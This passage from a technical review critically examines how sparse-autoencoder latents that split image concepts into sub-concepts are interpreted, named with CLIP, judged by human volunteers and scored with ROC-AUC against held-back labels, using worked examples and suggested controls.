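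The 99th percentile is still a strong activation, roughly the hundredth strongest among 10,000 training images. The invented latent is active on 600 images, so most of them would activate it less strongly than that. The comparison is rough because ordinary units are active to some degree on most images, while SAE latents are active on few.

The drop may not be entirely due to people being inattentive or bad at the task. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the participants with a program that picks whichever test image is most similar to one of the nine strongest examples. Its accuracy also fell as the test images became less extreme, whether it compared colours, visual structure or class labels. The weaker images probably have less in common with the prototypes.

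The program is a rough substitute for people. It predicted their choices moderately well for the early layers of a network, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.71. It did less well for later layers, and concept embeddings come from the end of a network.

### One neuron, several meanings

The best-known warning about relying on strongest examples comes from research on text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. In a set of questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, they described events and began with a date, and in a set of novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

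Anyone who had seen only one of these sets would have been confident about what the neuron responded to. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem in other neurons, counting an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets.

They also checked how easily people find patterns. Two annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group was a neuron's top ten, the top ten for a random direction in the embedding space, or ten random sentences.

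| Ten sentences from | Groups in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| The top of a neuron's range | 80% |
| The top of a random direction's range | 82% |
| Anywhere in the dataset | 14% |

The annotators found too few patterns in the random sentences to have been simply imagining them. But they found patterns as often in the top sentences for random directions as in those for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to two properties of the embeddings. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and to share a topic, even if the direction has no general meaning.

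This is a serious problem for concept splitting because image embeddings also place similar images close together. The top 16 images for almost any direction in a 16-number concept embedding could look alike, so a coherent set of prototypes is weak evidence that the SAE has found a sub-concept. A simple control would be to mix the prototypes of real latents with those of random directions and ask people to name each set without knowing which kind it is. If people can name the random sets just as often, the prototypes are not evidence that the latents are sub-concepts.

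BERT's neurons are not SAE latents, however, and SAEs exist partly because single neurons tend to mix several meanings.

### Tests on sparse autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested SAE latents using a small language model, without anyone having to put a latent's meaning into words. A judge sees five short texts. Four activate the same latent, at strengths within the same tenth of its range, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other latents but not this one. The judge has to find the intruder, and random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

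Paulo and Belrose judged 56 latents themselves. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest bands. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The weak activations were harder to interpret but not meaningless, because accuracy stayed well above chance even in the lowest bands.

In a second version, all five texts activated the latent, but one came from a different band of activation strength. If a latent represented a single yes-or-no property, texts from different bands should look the same. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, a language model picked out the odd one 51% of the time, so for many latents the weak examples differ from the strong ones. With four weak texts and one strong one, the model was right only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong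 text looked like the clearest member of the group.

The share of readable latents varies a lot between models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to 141 latents of Boltz-1, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. In trials covering all bands of activation, 61 latents scored significantly better than chance, compared with about seven expected by luck.

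Zhang and Wang carried out the largest of these tests, on more than 600 SAEs for language models. One language model wrote a description of each latent from strongly activating examples. Another used the description to rank three new texts by how strongly they would activate the latent, with one text each from the low, medium and high parts of its range. The second model got the order right more than 60% of the time, compared with one time in six for random guessing.

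The latents that accounted for the largest share of the total activation scored slightly lower than the others, at 61.8% against 64.1%. The gap was widest for BatchTopK, the type of SAE that Hill and colleagues use, where the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.5% and the least dominant scored 69.9%. When "fruit" is split, the latents that contribute most to the embedding may therefore be somewhat harder to describe.

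Zhang and Wang also explain how a name that covers half of a latent can pass a test. Suppose a latent is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of a text collection. If the top examples all mention Socrates, people will name the latent "Socrates". A random set of test sentences will probably contain neither, so the name correctly predicts "inactive" every time and appears perfect. A test needs enough active examples from the whole range of activation strengths.

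These experiments suggest that many SAE latents have a meaning people can recognise, and that the strongest examples make that meaning look clearer than it is. None of the experiments used concept embeddings.

### Contrasts, criticisms and predictions

Most of these problems take little work to fix. The first fix is to show near misses, which other latents under the same parent can supply without any labels. To check a latent that seems to mean "red apple", one can find latents with similar directions and show images that activate them but not the original latent. If these images show green apples, the label "apple" is too broad. If they show red apples in bowls, "red apple" may be too broad as well. Paulo and Belrose's intruders could also be chosen from these near misses, which would make the test harder than telling fruit from unrelated objects.

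Another remedy is to look for active images that don't resemble the strongest ones. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues for showing prototypes together with "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent poorly. Borowski and colleagues cite the paper for the idea that negative examples help people understand data. The criticisms of a latent could be the active images least similar to its top 16, according to an image encoder such as DINOv2. For the invented latent, these would probably be pears and oranges, and seeing even a few would prevent anyone from calling it "red apple".

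To guard against the BERT illusion, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. PseudoKitchens has only five kitchen layouts, so one could interpret the latents using images from four of them and check the names on the fifth. This would expose a latent that responds to a particular worktop. Photographs of real kitchens would be a stronger test, because the fifth kitchen has the same renderer and recipes as the other four.

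The last remedy is to write down a prediction before looking at more images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that inspecting examples by eye invites cherry-picking and, like a Rorschach test, can lead researchers to see what they already believe. They recommend stating falsifiable hypotheses and showing where each example lies in the whole distribution. "This latent is about red apples" is too vague to test. A testable version is "At least 80% of the images in every band show a red apple, on any surface." For the invented latent, this prediction would fail in the second band, where the share is 29%.

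*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives a way to score such a prediction. It defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement in people's predictions on examples they haven't seen:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation})$$

The score depends heavily on the test images. Suppose that half of them activate the invented latent, half don't, and none of the inactive ones shows a red apple. Without a name, people can only guess and are right half the time. If the active images all come from the very top of the range, the name "red apple" gives the right answer every time, so $U$ is 0.5. If they are a random sample of all active images, the name is right for a third of them and for all of the inactive ones. Accuracy is then 67%, and $U$ falls to 0.17.

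The survey also recommends measuring whether different people interpret the same explanation in the same way. For prototypes, two people could independently name the latent, then each use their name to predict which of the same new images activate it. If one writes "apple" and the other "red apple", their predictions will differ on green apples, and the latent's values on those images will show which name fits better.

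## Naming sub-concepts automatically and asking people to judge

Splitting all 55 broad concepts on ImageNet would produce about 1.35 million latents, too many to name by hand, and ImageNet has no concept bank to match them against. Hill and colleagues therefore used CLIP to choose the names and asked 20 volunteers whether the results made sense.

### Choosing a word with CLIP

Because CLIP gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, a direction that separates one kind of image from the rest should also point towards words for that kind. Hill and colleagues name a sub-concept in five steps:

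1. Take the labels, 0 or 1, that concept splitting gave to ImageNet's training images.
2. Train a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings to separate the images labelled 1 from the rest.
3. Compute CLIP's text embedding for each of 20,000 common English words.
4. Feed each text embedding to the probe as if it came from an image.
5. Keep the word with the highest score.

They adapted this from *Discover-then-Name* (2024), in which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained an SAE directly on CLIP's image embeddings. Each latent's direction therefore lies in the space that CLIP uses for both images and words, so Rao and colleagues could pick the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity with it. In concept splitting, a latent's direction lies in a 16-dimensional concept embedding space that has no word embeddings, so words can't be compared with it directly. The probe avoids this problem,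 but it describes the images that received the label, not the latent itself.

The images a probe has to reject also affect what it learns. Suppose 1,300 of the 1.23 million training images show an apple and 400 of those show a red one. A probe that detects any apple is wrong on only 900 images, or 0.07%, so learning about colour would barely improve its accuracy. The best-scoring word will then probably be "apple", which only repeats the parent concept. Using only other apples as negative examples would train the probe to detect what distinguishes the red ones, and the best-scoring word might then be "red".

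Automatic naming can also fail when a latent's direction leaves out the parent concept. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP embeddings of image patches. Its latent for baked potatoes encoded only what distinguishes them from potatoes in general, and the closest word was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. Adding the directions of the parent latents before looking up the closest word fixed the name.

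### What the word list leaves out

The procedure always returns a word from the list, even if none fits. No single English word means "red apple", so the procedure can at best name that sub-concept "red" or "apple".

Rao and colleagues used the same kind of list and showed how much the names depend on it. Two of their latents were named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added those two phrases to the list, each latent got the right one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with a well-known bridge of the matching type. Someone who saw only the name "lisbon" could not tell that the latent was about bridges.

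Wittenmayer and colleagues used a longer list that combined common words, words people had rated as concrete, multi-word expressions, and frequent words and word pairs from web captions. They also put each entry into short sentences, because CLIP learned from captions and is sensitive to grammar. The usual template, "a photo of a …", favours nouns, so they added templates for verbs and adjectives. They report that some fine-grained latents with consistent images still get poor names.

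*Sparse CLIP* (2026) uses 98,619 words and avoids the separate lookup. Its features respond to both images and text, so the words that activate a feature most strongly serve as its name.

Language models can also generate a list of concepts on request. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), GPT-4o mini proposes 25 visual concepts of two or three words for each ImageNet class. Under the prompt's rules, the concepts can't include the class name, so for the class "apple", "glossy red skin" would be allowed but "red apple" would not. For concept splitting, requiring the parent concept's name in every phrase would make more sense.

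Longer phrases can also be matched to the wrong images because CLIP treats a text much like an unordered set of words when comparing it with an image, according to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025). A picture of a red apple next to a green pear may therefore match "green apple" nearly as well as "red apple".

### Where image and text embeddings disagree

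The probe learns from images and then scores words, although CLIP places images and words in different regions of its space. *Mind the Gap* (2022) named this the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) trained a CLIP model from scratch and found no gap at the start of training, but by the end a linear classifier could tell image embeddings from text embeddings perfectly.

The gap does less damage to naming than one might expect. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the probe's weights and $b$ its bias, and suppose that the text embedding of every word $v$ is a typical image embedding $\mathbf{x}_v$ minus the same vector $\mathbf{g}$. The word's score is then

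$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_v - \mathbf{g}) + b = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_v + b) - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

The last term is the same for every word, so only the part of the gap that varies from word to word can change which word is chosen.

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, measured how constant the gap is. For ImageNet classes, its average length was 1.00, where every embedding has length 1, and its average cosine with the mean gap was 0.83. The part that varies between classes therefore has a length of roughly 0.56. That is probably too little to confuse "ship" with "apple", but it could easily decide between "ship" and "boat". Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting the average image embedding from images and the average text embedding from texts before using a classifier on both. This removes only the constant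 part of the gap, which doesn't affect the ranking of words.

### Descriptions written by models

A vision-language model can describe images in its own words, without choosing from a list. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses LLaVA-72B to describe the visual latents of an SAE. The model then sorts each description into one of six categories: scene, object, part, material, texture or colour. A description such as "red apple" doesn't fit neatly into one category, because it names an object defined partly by its colour.

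A fluent description can still be wrong, so researchers usually check it by detection. A second model, or a person, sees only the description and a new example, and predicts whether the latent is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a careful version of this test to text. The describing model sees up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the latent's range. The test examples come from different articles and include up to 50 on which the latent is active and 50 random ones on which it isn't. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each test the other's descriptions.

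The paper also repeats the test with harder negatives, texts on which the latent is inactive but a latent with a similar direction is active. An invented example shows how much they can change the score. With yes-or-no predictions, the ROC-AUC is

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{\text{hit rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

Suppose a latent responds to red apples but is described only as "apple". All the active images show an apple, so the hit rate is 1. If the negatives are random images and 2% of them show an apple, the score is 0.99. If the negatives come from a neighbouring latent and 80% of them show green apples, the score falls to 0.60. The description "red apple" would score close to 1 with either set of negatives.

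Wittenmayer and colleagues took the ten most active latents in each photograph and asked GPT-5 mini whether the things they named were there. Names from their method scored 42.8 percentage points higher than ten random names from its own list. The difference was 20.4 points for Discover-then-Name and 26.2 for MSAE, a method based on Matryoshka SAEs. Drawing the random names from each method's own list prevents a method from gaining an advantage just by naming common things. But "vehicle" is accepted as readily as "ship" for a picture of a ship, so the score does not measure whether a method produces finer names, which is the purpose of concept splitting.

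### The ImageNet study

Hill and colleagues recruited their 20 volunteers by word of mouth. Most were students and colleagues from their own and other universities, or friends and family, and nobody was paid. Each volunteer could answer up to 100 questions in a web application and stop at any time. The questions were of two kinds:

- **Relationship:** "Is X an example of Y?", where X is the name of a sub-concept and Y the name of its parent. In the control questions, X was a random word from the naming list.
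- **Image label:** "Does this image show X?", with an image that concept splitting had labelled as having the sub-concept. In the control questions, the image was a random one from ImageNet.

The instructions warned that a program had generated some of the words, and told people to ignore plurals, so a single lion counted as "lions". Hill and colleagues discarded each person's first five answers to each kind of question, to allow for learning. The remaining 1,700 answers average 85 per person out of a possible 90, so most volunteers must have finished or nearly finished.

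| Question | Yes | No | Not sure | They are the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, chosen name | 241 (60.6%) | 109 (27.4%) | 19 (4.8%) | 29 (7.3%) | 398 |
| Relationship, random word | 16 (3.8%) | 387 (91.3%) | 20 (4.7%) | 1 (0.2%) | 424 |
| Image label, labelled image | 244 (54.8%) | 172 (38.7%) | 29 (6.5%) | – | 445 |
| Image label, random image | 4 (0.9%) | 424 (97.9%) | 5 (1.2%) | – | 433 |

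Hill and colleagues count both "Yes" and "They are the same" as related, and report that people found the names related to the parent about 68% of the time, compared with 4% for random words. The 60.6% for "Yes" alone is a better measure of concept splitting, because a sub-concept with the same name as its parent adds nothing.

### Why the controls are easy to beat

Most words in a list of 20,000 common words have nothing to do with vehicles, so almost any sensible procedure would beat picking one at random. The relationship question also involves no images, so if a latent responds to trucks and CLIP names it "ships", people will still agree that ships are an example of vehicles.

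Even a meaningless split could score well, because only images that contain the parent concept can be labeled 1. Suppose a latent selects a random subset of the vehicle images. The probe would learn to distinguish vehicles from everything else, and the winning word might be "vehicle". People would then answer "They are the same" to one question, which Hill and colleagues count as a success, and "Yes" for nearly every image.

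This probably didn't happen often, since people judged the two names to be the same in only 7.3% of answers. Most names were narrower than the parent, and a random image is less likely to fit a narrow name. But a random ImageNet photograph is still too weak a comparison. If a tenth of all images show vehicles and a tenth of those show ships, a random image shows a ship 1% of the time and a random vehicle image does 10% of the time, so 54.8% would still be impressive. If a parent had only two equally common kinds, however, a random image of the parent would fit the name half the time, and 54.8% would be barely better than chance. Parents like "plant" and "tool" have many kinds, so the true baseline is probably much nearer to 10% than to 50%.

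Better controls would have been simple to add. The image question could have included images of the same parent that lack the sub-concept's label. The question about names could have used those of sibling sub-concepts, asking whether a labelled image shows "ships", "trucks" or "bicycles". In a study with 72 people, *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) took all the wrong options from other concepts in the same dictionary. Random controls remain common, though. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to name 908 latents in one or two words and found that the answers were closer to the assigned names than to random ones. The answers might also have been closer to a sibling's name than to random ones.

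### How certain the percentages are

Hill and colleagues used a chi-square test, leaving out the "Not sure" answers, and report that both differences from the controls are significant at $p < 0.01$. The test assumes that all the answers are independent, but each volunteer gave about 22 answers to the question about labelled images, and a lenient volunteer says "Yes" more often in all of them. Answers about the same sub-concept also tend to agree, because a bad name affects everyone who judges it.

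Correcting for this wouldn't overturn the comparison with the controls. The chi-square statistic for the image question is about 339, and it would still be far above the threshold if the effective sample size were only a tenth of the number of answers. The correction matters more for the 54.8% figure. With 445 independent answers, the margin of error would be about 4.6 percentage points. If answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 445 answers are equivalent to about 142 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 8 points. Correlation between answers about the same sub-concept would widen it further, by an amount that depends on how many sub-concepts the questions covered. Hill and colleagues do not report that number or how they selected the sub-concepts.

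They also give no results for individual sub-concepts, and very different results could produce the same average. Perhaps slightly more than half of the names fit all their images and the others fit none, in which case one could discard the bad names and keep a set of reliable sub-concepts. Or perhaps every name fits slightly more than half of its images, and none of the labels is good enough for training a model.

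### A bad name or a bad split

When a volunteer said that an image did not show "ships", the fault could have been in the name or in the latent itself. The latent may respond consistently to harbours, in which case a better word list would help. Or it may respond to an odd mixture of ships, aircraft hangars and bridges, for which no good name exists.

Rao and colleagues separated the two possibilities in their own study of 22 people. For each of 24 units, 15 of them SAE latents, respondents saw twelve strongly activating images and the assigned word. They rated whether the images had something in common and, separately, whether the word described it, with "Not Applicable" as an option if they saw nothing in common. Some latents were consistent but badly named. Images were also less consistent for latents whose direction was far from every word, so a low similarity score suggests there may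 be nothing to name. However, all the images came from the top of each latent's range, so the ratings are limited evidence about its weaker activations.

A study of concept splitting could combine the best of these designs. It might use 60 sub-concepts chosen at random and 20 decoys, each a random set of images of one parent. Three separate groups of people would then do the following:

1. **Find the intruder.** People see four images with the label and one image of the same parent without it, and pick the odd one out. No names appear, so this tests only the split.
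2. **Write a name.** Other people see labelled images from the latent's whole range and describe what they share, or answer that they share nothing.
3. **Apply a name.** A third group sees a name and one image of the parent, which has the label half the time, and decides whether the name fits. The name may be CLIP's, the one that people wrote, or that of a sibling.

| Intruder found | Human name predicts the label | CLIP's name predicts the label | Likely explanation |
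|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The split and the name are both good |
| Yes | Yes | No | The split is good but CLIP named it badly |
| Yes | No | No | The images share something that people find hard to put into words |
| No | No | No | The split is bad |

If many of the unlabelled images in the third task fit the name, either the name is too broad or the latent misses cases it should cover. The ImageNet study could not reveal this.

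The decoys show how often people find a pattern in a random set. In their consistency ratings, Wittenmayer and colleagues included similar questions, with images from unrelated latents, but excluded participants who gave such a set a high score. Here it would be better to keep those participants and report how often people find a pattern in the decoys. To account for repeated answers, the analysis should resample whole participants and whole sub-concepts instead of single answers.

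Such a study need not be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used 90 images per neuron and two raters per image in its crowdsourced test of neuron descriptions, at $0.004 per rating. With the same design and rate, testing three names for each of the 80 candidates would cost about $173. At the $0.10 per question that Wittenmayer and colleagues paid, it would cost about $4,300.

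## Checking a meaning against held-back labels

Human judges need time for every name and image they test. If a dataset already has fine labels, a program can compare them with the latents on every image, which takes almost no human time. Hill and colleagues do this on five datasets, each with its own concept bank of held-back labels.

### From bank label to score

For a parent concept such as "the first digit is greater than 3", the procedure is:

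1. List the bank labels that could be its sub-concepts, here "the first digit is 0" up to "the first digit is 6".
2. Split the parent, so that every latent gives each training image a 0 or a 1.
3. Compute the ROC-AUC between each bank label and the labels from each latent.
4. Assign each bank label to the latent with the highest ROC-AUC, provided that this is above 0.7.
5. Drop every latent that matches no bank label.
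6. Train a HiCEM on the coarse labels and on the labels from the remaining latents.
7. Compute the ROC-AUC between the HiCEM's predictions on test images and the bank labels.

The published scores come from step 7, so they describe the retrained model directly and the latents only indirectly. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill and colleagues use the same cut-off for finer labels such as "red apple".

Four of the five datasets appeared earlier. The fifth, AwA2, contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Its coarse labels merge finer ones. For example, "weapons" covers horns, claws and tusks, and "patterned" covers patches, spots and stripes.

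As a control, Hill and colleagues trained a HiCEM of the same design with the coarse labels but without the labels from splitting. They matched its sub-concepts to the bank using its predictions on the training images. The table gives the mean ROC-AUC on test images, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Dataset | HiCEM with splitting | Control |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.01 |
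| SHAPES | 0.93 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.02 |
| CUB | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.00 |
| AwA2 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.00 |
| PseudoKitchens | 0.88 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.06 |

An ordinary CEM trained on the same discovered labels had the same five averages as the HiCEM, so the advantage over the control comes from the labels, not the new architecture. Hill and colleagues also tested label-free concept bottleneck models, which use CLIP to decide which images show each named concept. These reached 0.75 on SHAPES, 0.77 on CUB and 0.78 on AwA2.

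### What ROC-AUC measures for yes-or-no labels

ROC-AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores above a random image without it, where a tie counts as half. A latent's labels are only 0 or 1, so ties are common. Let $h$ be the share of images with the concept on which the latent is active, and $r$ the share of images without it on which the latent is inactive. The latent ranks a pair correctly with probability $hr$. It gives a tie if it is active on both images, with probability $h(1-r)$, or on neither, with probability $(1-h)r$. Adding these up gives the formula used earlier for yes-or-no predictions:

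$$\text{ROC-AUC} = hr + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[h(1-r) + (1-h)r\big] = \frac{h + r}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is the mean of two hit rates, one for images with the concept and one for images without it. The two rates count equally, even if one group is twenty times larger than the other.

Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 training images contain fruit, and 200 of those show a red apple. The table compares four invented latents as candidates for "red apple". Precision is the share of a latent's active images that show a red apple, and F1 combines precision with $h$.

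| Latent | Active on red apples | Active on other fruit | ROC-AUC, fruit images | ROC-AUC, all images | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely related to red apples | 110 | 380 | 0.725 | 0.76 | 22% | 0.32 |
| Sliced red apples only | 60 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 100% | 0.46 |
| All apples | 200 | 800 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 20% | 0.33 |
| All fruit | 200 | 3,800 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.10 |

The first latent passes the 0.7 cut-off although nearly four out of five of its active images show no red apple. It is active on 55% of the red apples and only 10% of the other fruit, but that 10% is 380 images. The second latent is active only on red apples but still fails, because a latent with no false alarms must be active on more than 40% of the images with a concept to pass. The rule therefore tends to discard the narrow latents that feature splitting produces.

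The third latent has the highest ROC-AUC in the table, but its correct name is "apple". If the SAE has no better latent for "red apple", the matching rule will name this one "red apple". As Hill and colleagues describe it, the rule also allows the same latent to match "apple".

Training a HiCEM on a latent's labels can raise the score further. Suppose the first latent's errors are unrelated to anything in the image. A model trained on its labels would learn to predict about 0.55 for red apples and 0.10 for other fruit. Every red apple would rank above every other fruit, so the model's ROC-AUC would be 1, even though only 22% of the positive labels it learned from were right. If the 380 false alarms shared a feature, such as a red background, the model would learn that feature too, and its score would stay low. A good score in step 7 therefore shows that the retrained model ranks images well,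 but it is only weak evidence of the latent's precision.

### What the parent alone would score

The latent in the last row of the table only repeats the parent. Its ROC-AUC is 0.50 on images with fruit, as expected for a latent that has split nothing. The score rises to 0.81 on all images because the 6,000 images without fruit count as correct rejections of "red apple".

The same thing may affect the published scores. The paper doesn't say which images they cover, but its diagram of the method marks images without the parent as lacking the sub-concept. This suggests that the scores cover all images, though anyone relying on them would need to check the released code. Hill and colleagues report no baseline for a model that predicts from the parent alone, but we can estimate one from the make-up of the datasets.

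In MNIST-ADD, take a perfect detector for "the first digit is greater than 3" and assume that all seven digits are equally common. As a detector for "the first digit is 4", it is right on every 4, wrong on every 5 and 6, and right on 0 to 3. Its ROC-AUC is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{4}{6}\right) = 0.83$$

and it is the same for 5 and 6. For each of the digits 0 to 3, the reverse detector, "not greater than 3", scores

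$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{3}{6}\right) = 0.75$$

The mean over the seven digits is 0.79. All seven values are above the cut-off, so a splitter that returned only copies of the parent could match the whole bank.

With 0.79 as the starting point, 0.93 looks less impressive, though it is still a clear improvement. One can also estimate how well the HiCEM distinguishes digits on the same side of the threshold, such as 4 from 5 and 6. Let $w$ be its mean ROC-AUC for those comparisons, and suppose that it never confuses a digit above 3 with one below. (Its ROC-AUC for the coarse labels is 0.99.) For a digit above 3, a third of the negatives are on the same side, and for the others half are. The mean over all images is then

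$$\frac{3\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{w}{3}\right) + 4\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{w}{2}\right)}{7} = \frac{4 + 3w}{7}$$

A mean of 0.93 corresponds to $w = 0.84$, and the control's mean of 0.86 corresponds to $w = 0.67$. If all images count, splitting therefore raises the more relevant score from 0.67 to 0.84. That gain is larger than the gain in the published averages, though the final score is lower.

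The control does better than the parent alone on this dataset, although it had no labels for single digits. A HiCEM computes a parent's probability from its most probable sub-concepts, so training on coarse labels ties the sub-concepts to the parent. Training on the sum encourages them to differ from one another.

The baseline can be uneven, as in SHAPES, whose bank has four shapes, four shape colours and four background colours. "Circle" is the only shape that is not a polygon, so reversing a perfect polygon detector gives a score of 1.00 for circle without any splitting. Unreversed, the detector scores 0.67 for square, triangle and hexagon. If two of the four colours count as light and two as dark, the light and dark labels score 0.83 for every colour. The mean over all twelve shapes and colours is 0.81.

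The baseline may be higher still on PseudoKitchens. Three of its ten recipes contain fruit: fruit salad, smoothie and banana bread. If each salad or smoothie has a 60% chance of including apples, then 12% of all images contain apples and 30% contain fruit. A perfect fruit detector would score 0.90 for "contains apples", slightly more than the HiCEM's average of 0.88. That comparison is unfair because the HiCEM has to recognise ingredients that are often partly hidden, and it reached only 0.91 on the coarse labels. A fair baseline would use the HiCEM's own probability for "contains fruit" as the score for "contains apples", which takes one line of code and no further training.

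### Picking the best of 12,288

With 12,288 latents to choose from, some will fit a rare label by luck. Suppose only ten training images show a certain kind of pepper, and every latent is active on a random tenth of the images. Each latent then has about a 1 in 6,800 chance of being active on six or more of those ten. On average, nearly two of the 12,288 latents will do this, each with a ROC-AUC of about 0.75 or higher.

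This kind of luck matters much less as examples become more common. With 200 red apples among 4,000 fruit images, the best of 12,288 random latents would reach only about 0.54. Unlike a random latent, though, a real one responds to a group of images with similar embeddings, and a group that formed around lighting or kitchen layout may happen to contain many red apples.

Hill and colleagues guard against chance matches. They choose latents on training images and score the HiCEM on test images, so a coincidence limited to the training images gives no advantage. They repeat the experiment with three random seeds, and the averages for splitting hardly vary. They also match the control's sub-concepts to the same bank, so the control benefits from selection too.

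The control benefits less, though, because it can have no more sub-concepts than the HiCEM it mirrors (at most seven per digit in MNIST-ADD), while the splitter starts with thousands of latents. The untrained dictionary suggested earlier would be a closer control if it went through the whole procedure, including the matching and the training of a HiCEM. If the resulting HiCEM also scored 0.93, the score would be due to using the bank labels to select latents.

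Test images don't correct the other selection effect, in which bank labels without a good latent drop out of the average. In the SHAPES calculation, the rule would remove square, triangle and hexagon, because their 0.67 is below the cut-off. The parent-only mean would then rise from 0.81 to 0.85 only because three failures were left out.

The published averages come without the number of bank labels that had a match, so the size of this effect is unknown. Suppose eight of the twelve grouped ingredients in PseudoKitchens had matches and averaged 0.88. Counting the other four as guesses, at 0.50, would lower the average to 0.75. The lower figure is more useful to someone who wants to know whether splitting "fruit" will find apples.

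The protocol also relies on the fine labels that concept splitting is supposed to make unnecessary. The check on MNIST-ADD uses 14 fine labels for each of 10,000 training images, and these labels determine which latents the HiCEM learns. The scores therefore show what the method can achieve when someone with full labels picks the latents. A user without labels would have to pick them by looking at prototypes, and would probably pick some worse ones.

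### Scores that react to a wrong label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit, which can be a neuron or an SAE latent. A useful score should drop when the description becomes clearly worse. They made descriptions worse in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the positive labels. This imitates a name that is too specific, such as "red apple" for an "apple" latent.
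- In the extra-labels test, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many. This imitates a name that is too general, such as "fruit" for an "apple" latent.

A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language models in eight settings, and on idealised units that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units for which each score fell.

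| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, concept label as truth | 53% | 100% | No |
| ROC-AUC, unit's activity as truth | 95% | 59% | No |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images with both the label and an active latent, divided by the number with at least one. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of positives found.

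ROC-AUC appears twice because it depends on which side one treats as the truth. Hill and colleagues treat the bank label as the truth and the latent or the HiCEM as the predictor, as in the first row. Oikarinen and colleagues usually do the reverse and ask how well the description predicts the unit's activity. This also swaps precision and recall. Their "recall" is the share of active inputs that have the concept, which most people would call precision, and their "precision" is what most people call recall. Showing people only images with an active latent, as Hill and colleagues did in the ImageNet study, measures only this "recall". It can't detect a name that is too general, since "object" would fit every image.

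Rare concepts cause most of the failures. Take a latent that matches a concept perfectly and remove half of the labels. The latent is still active on every image that has a label, and its false alarms are now the images that lost theirs. If the concept was present in a share $f$ of all images, the ROC-AUC becomes

$$1 - \frac{f}{2(2-f)}$$

ROC-AUC is 0.974 for a concept in 10% of images and 0.997 for one in 1%, while F1 falls to 0.67 in both cases. Sub-concepts are rarer than their parents, and SAE latents are meant to be active on few images, so concept splitting mostly involves concepts in the frequency range where ROC-AUC is least sensitive. Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories and got nearly the same results.

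In a second experiment, they used units with known meanings, such as those in a classifier's last layer, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. ROC-AUC averaged about 0.76, whichever side was treated as the truth.

Passing both tests doesn't by itself make a score reliable, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out. One drawback of F1 is that it depends on how common the concept is. A latent that is active on every image has an F1 of 0.10 if the concept is in 5% of images and 0.67 if it is in half of them. An F1 of 0.5 may be a good result for "red apple" and a poor one for "greater than 3", so each label needs its own baseline.

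### Several latents for one concept

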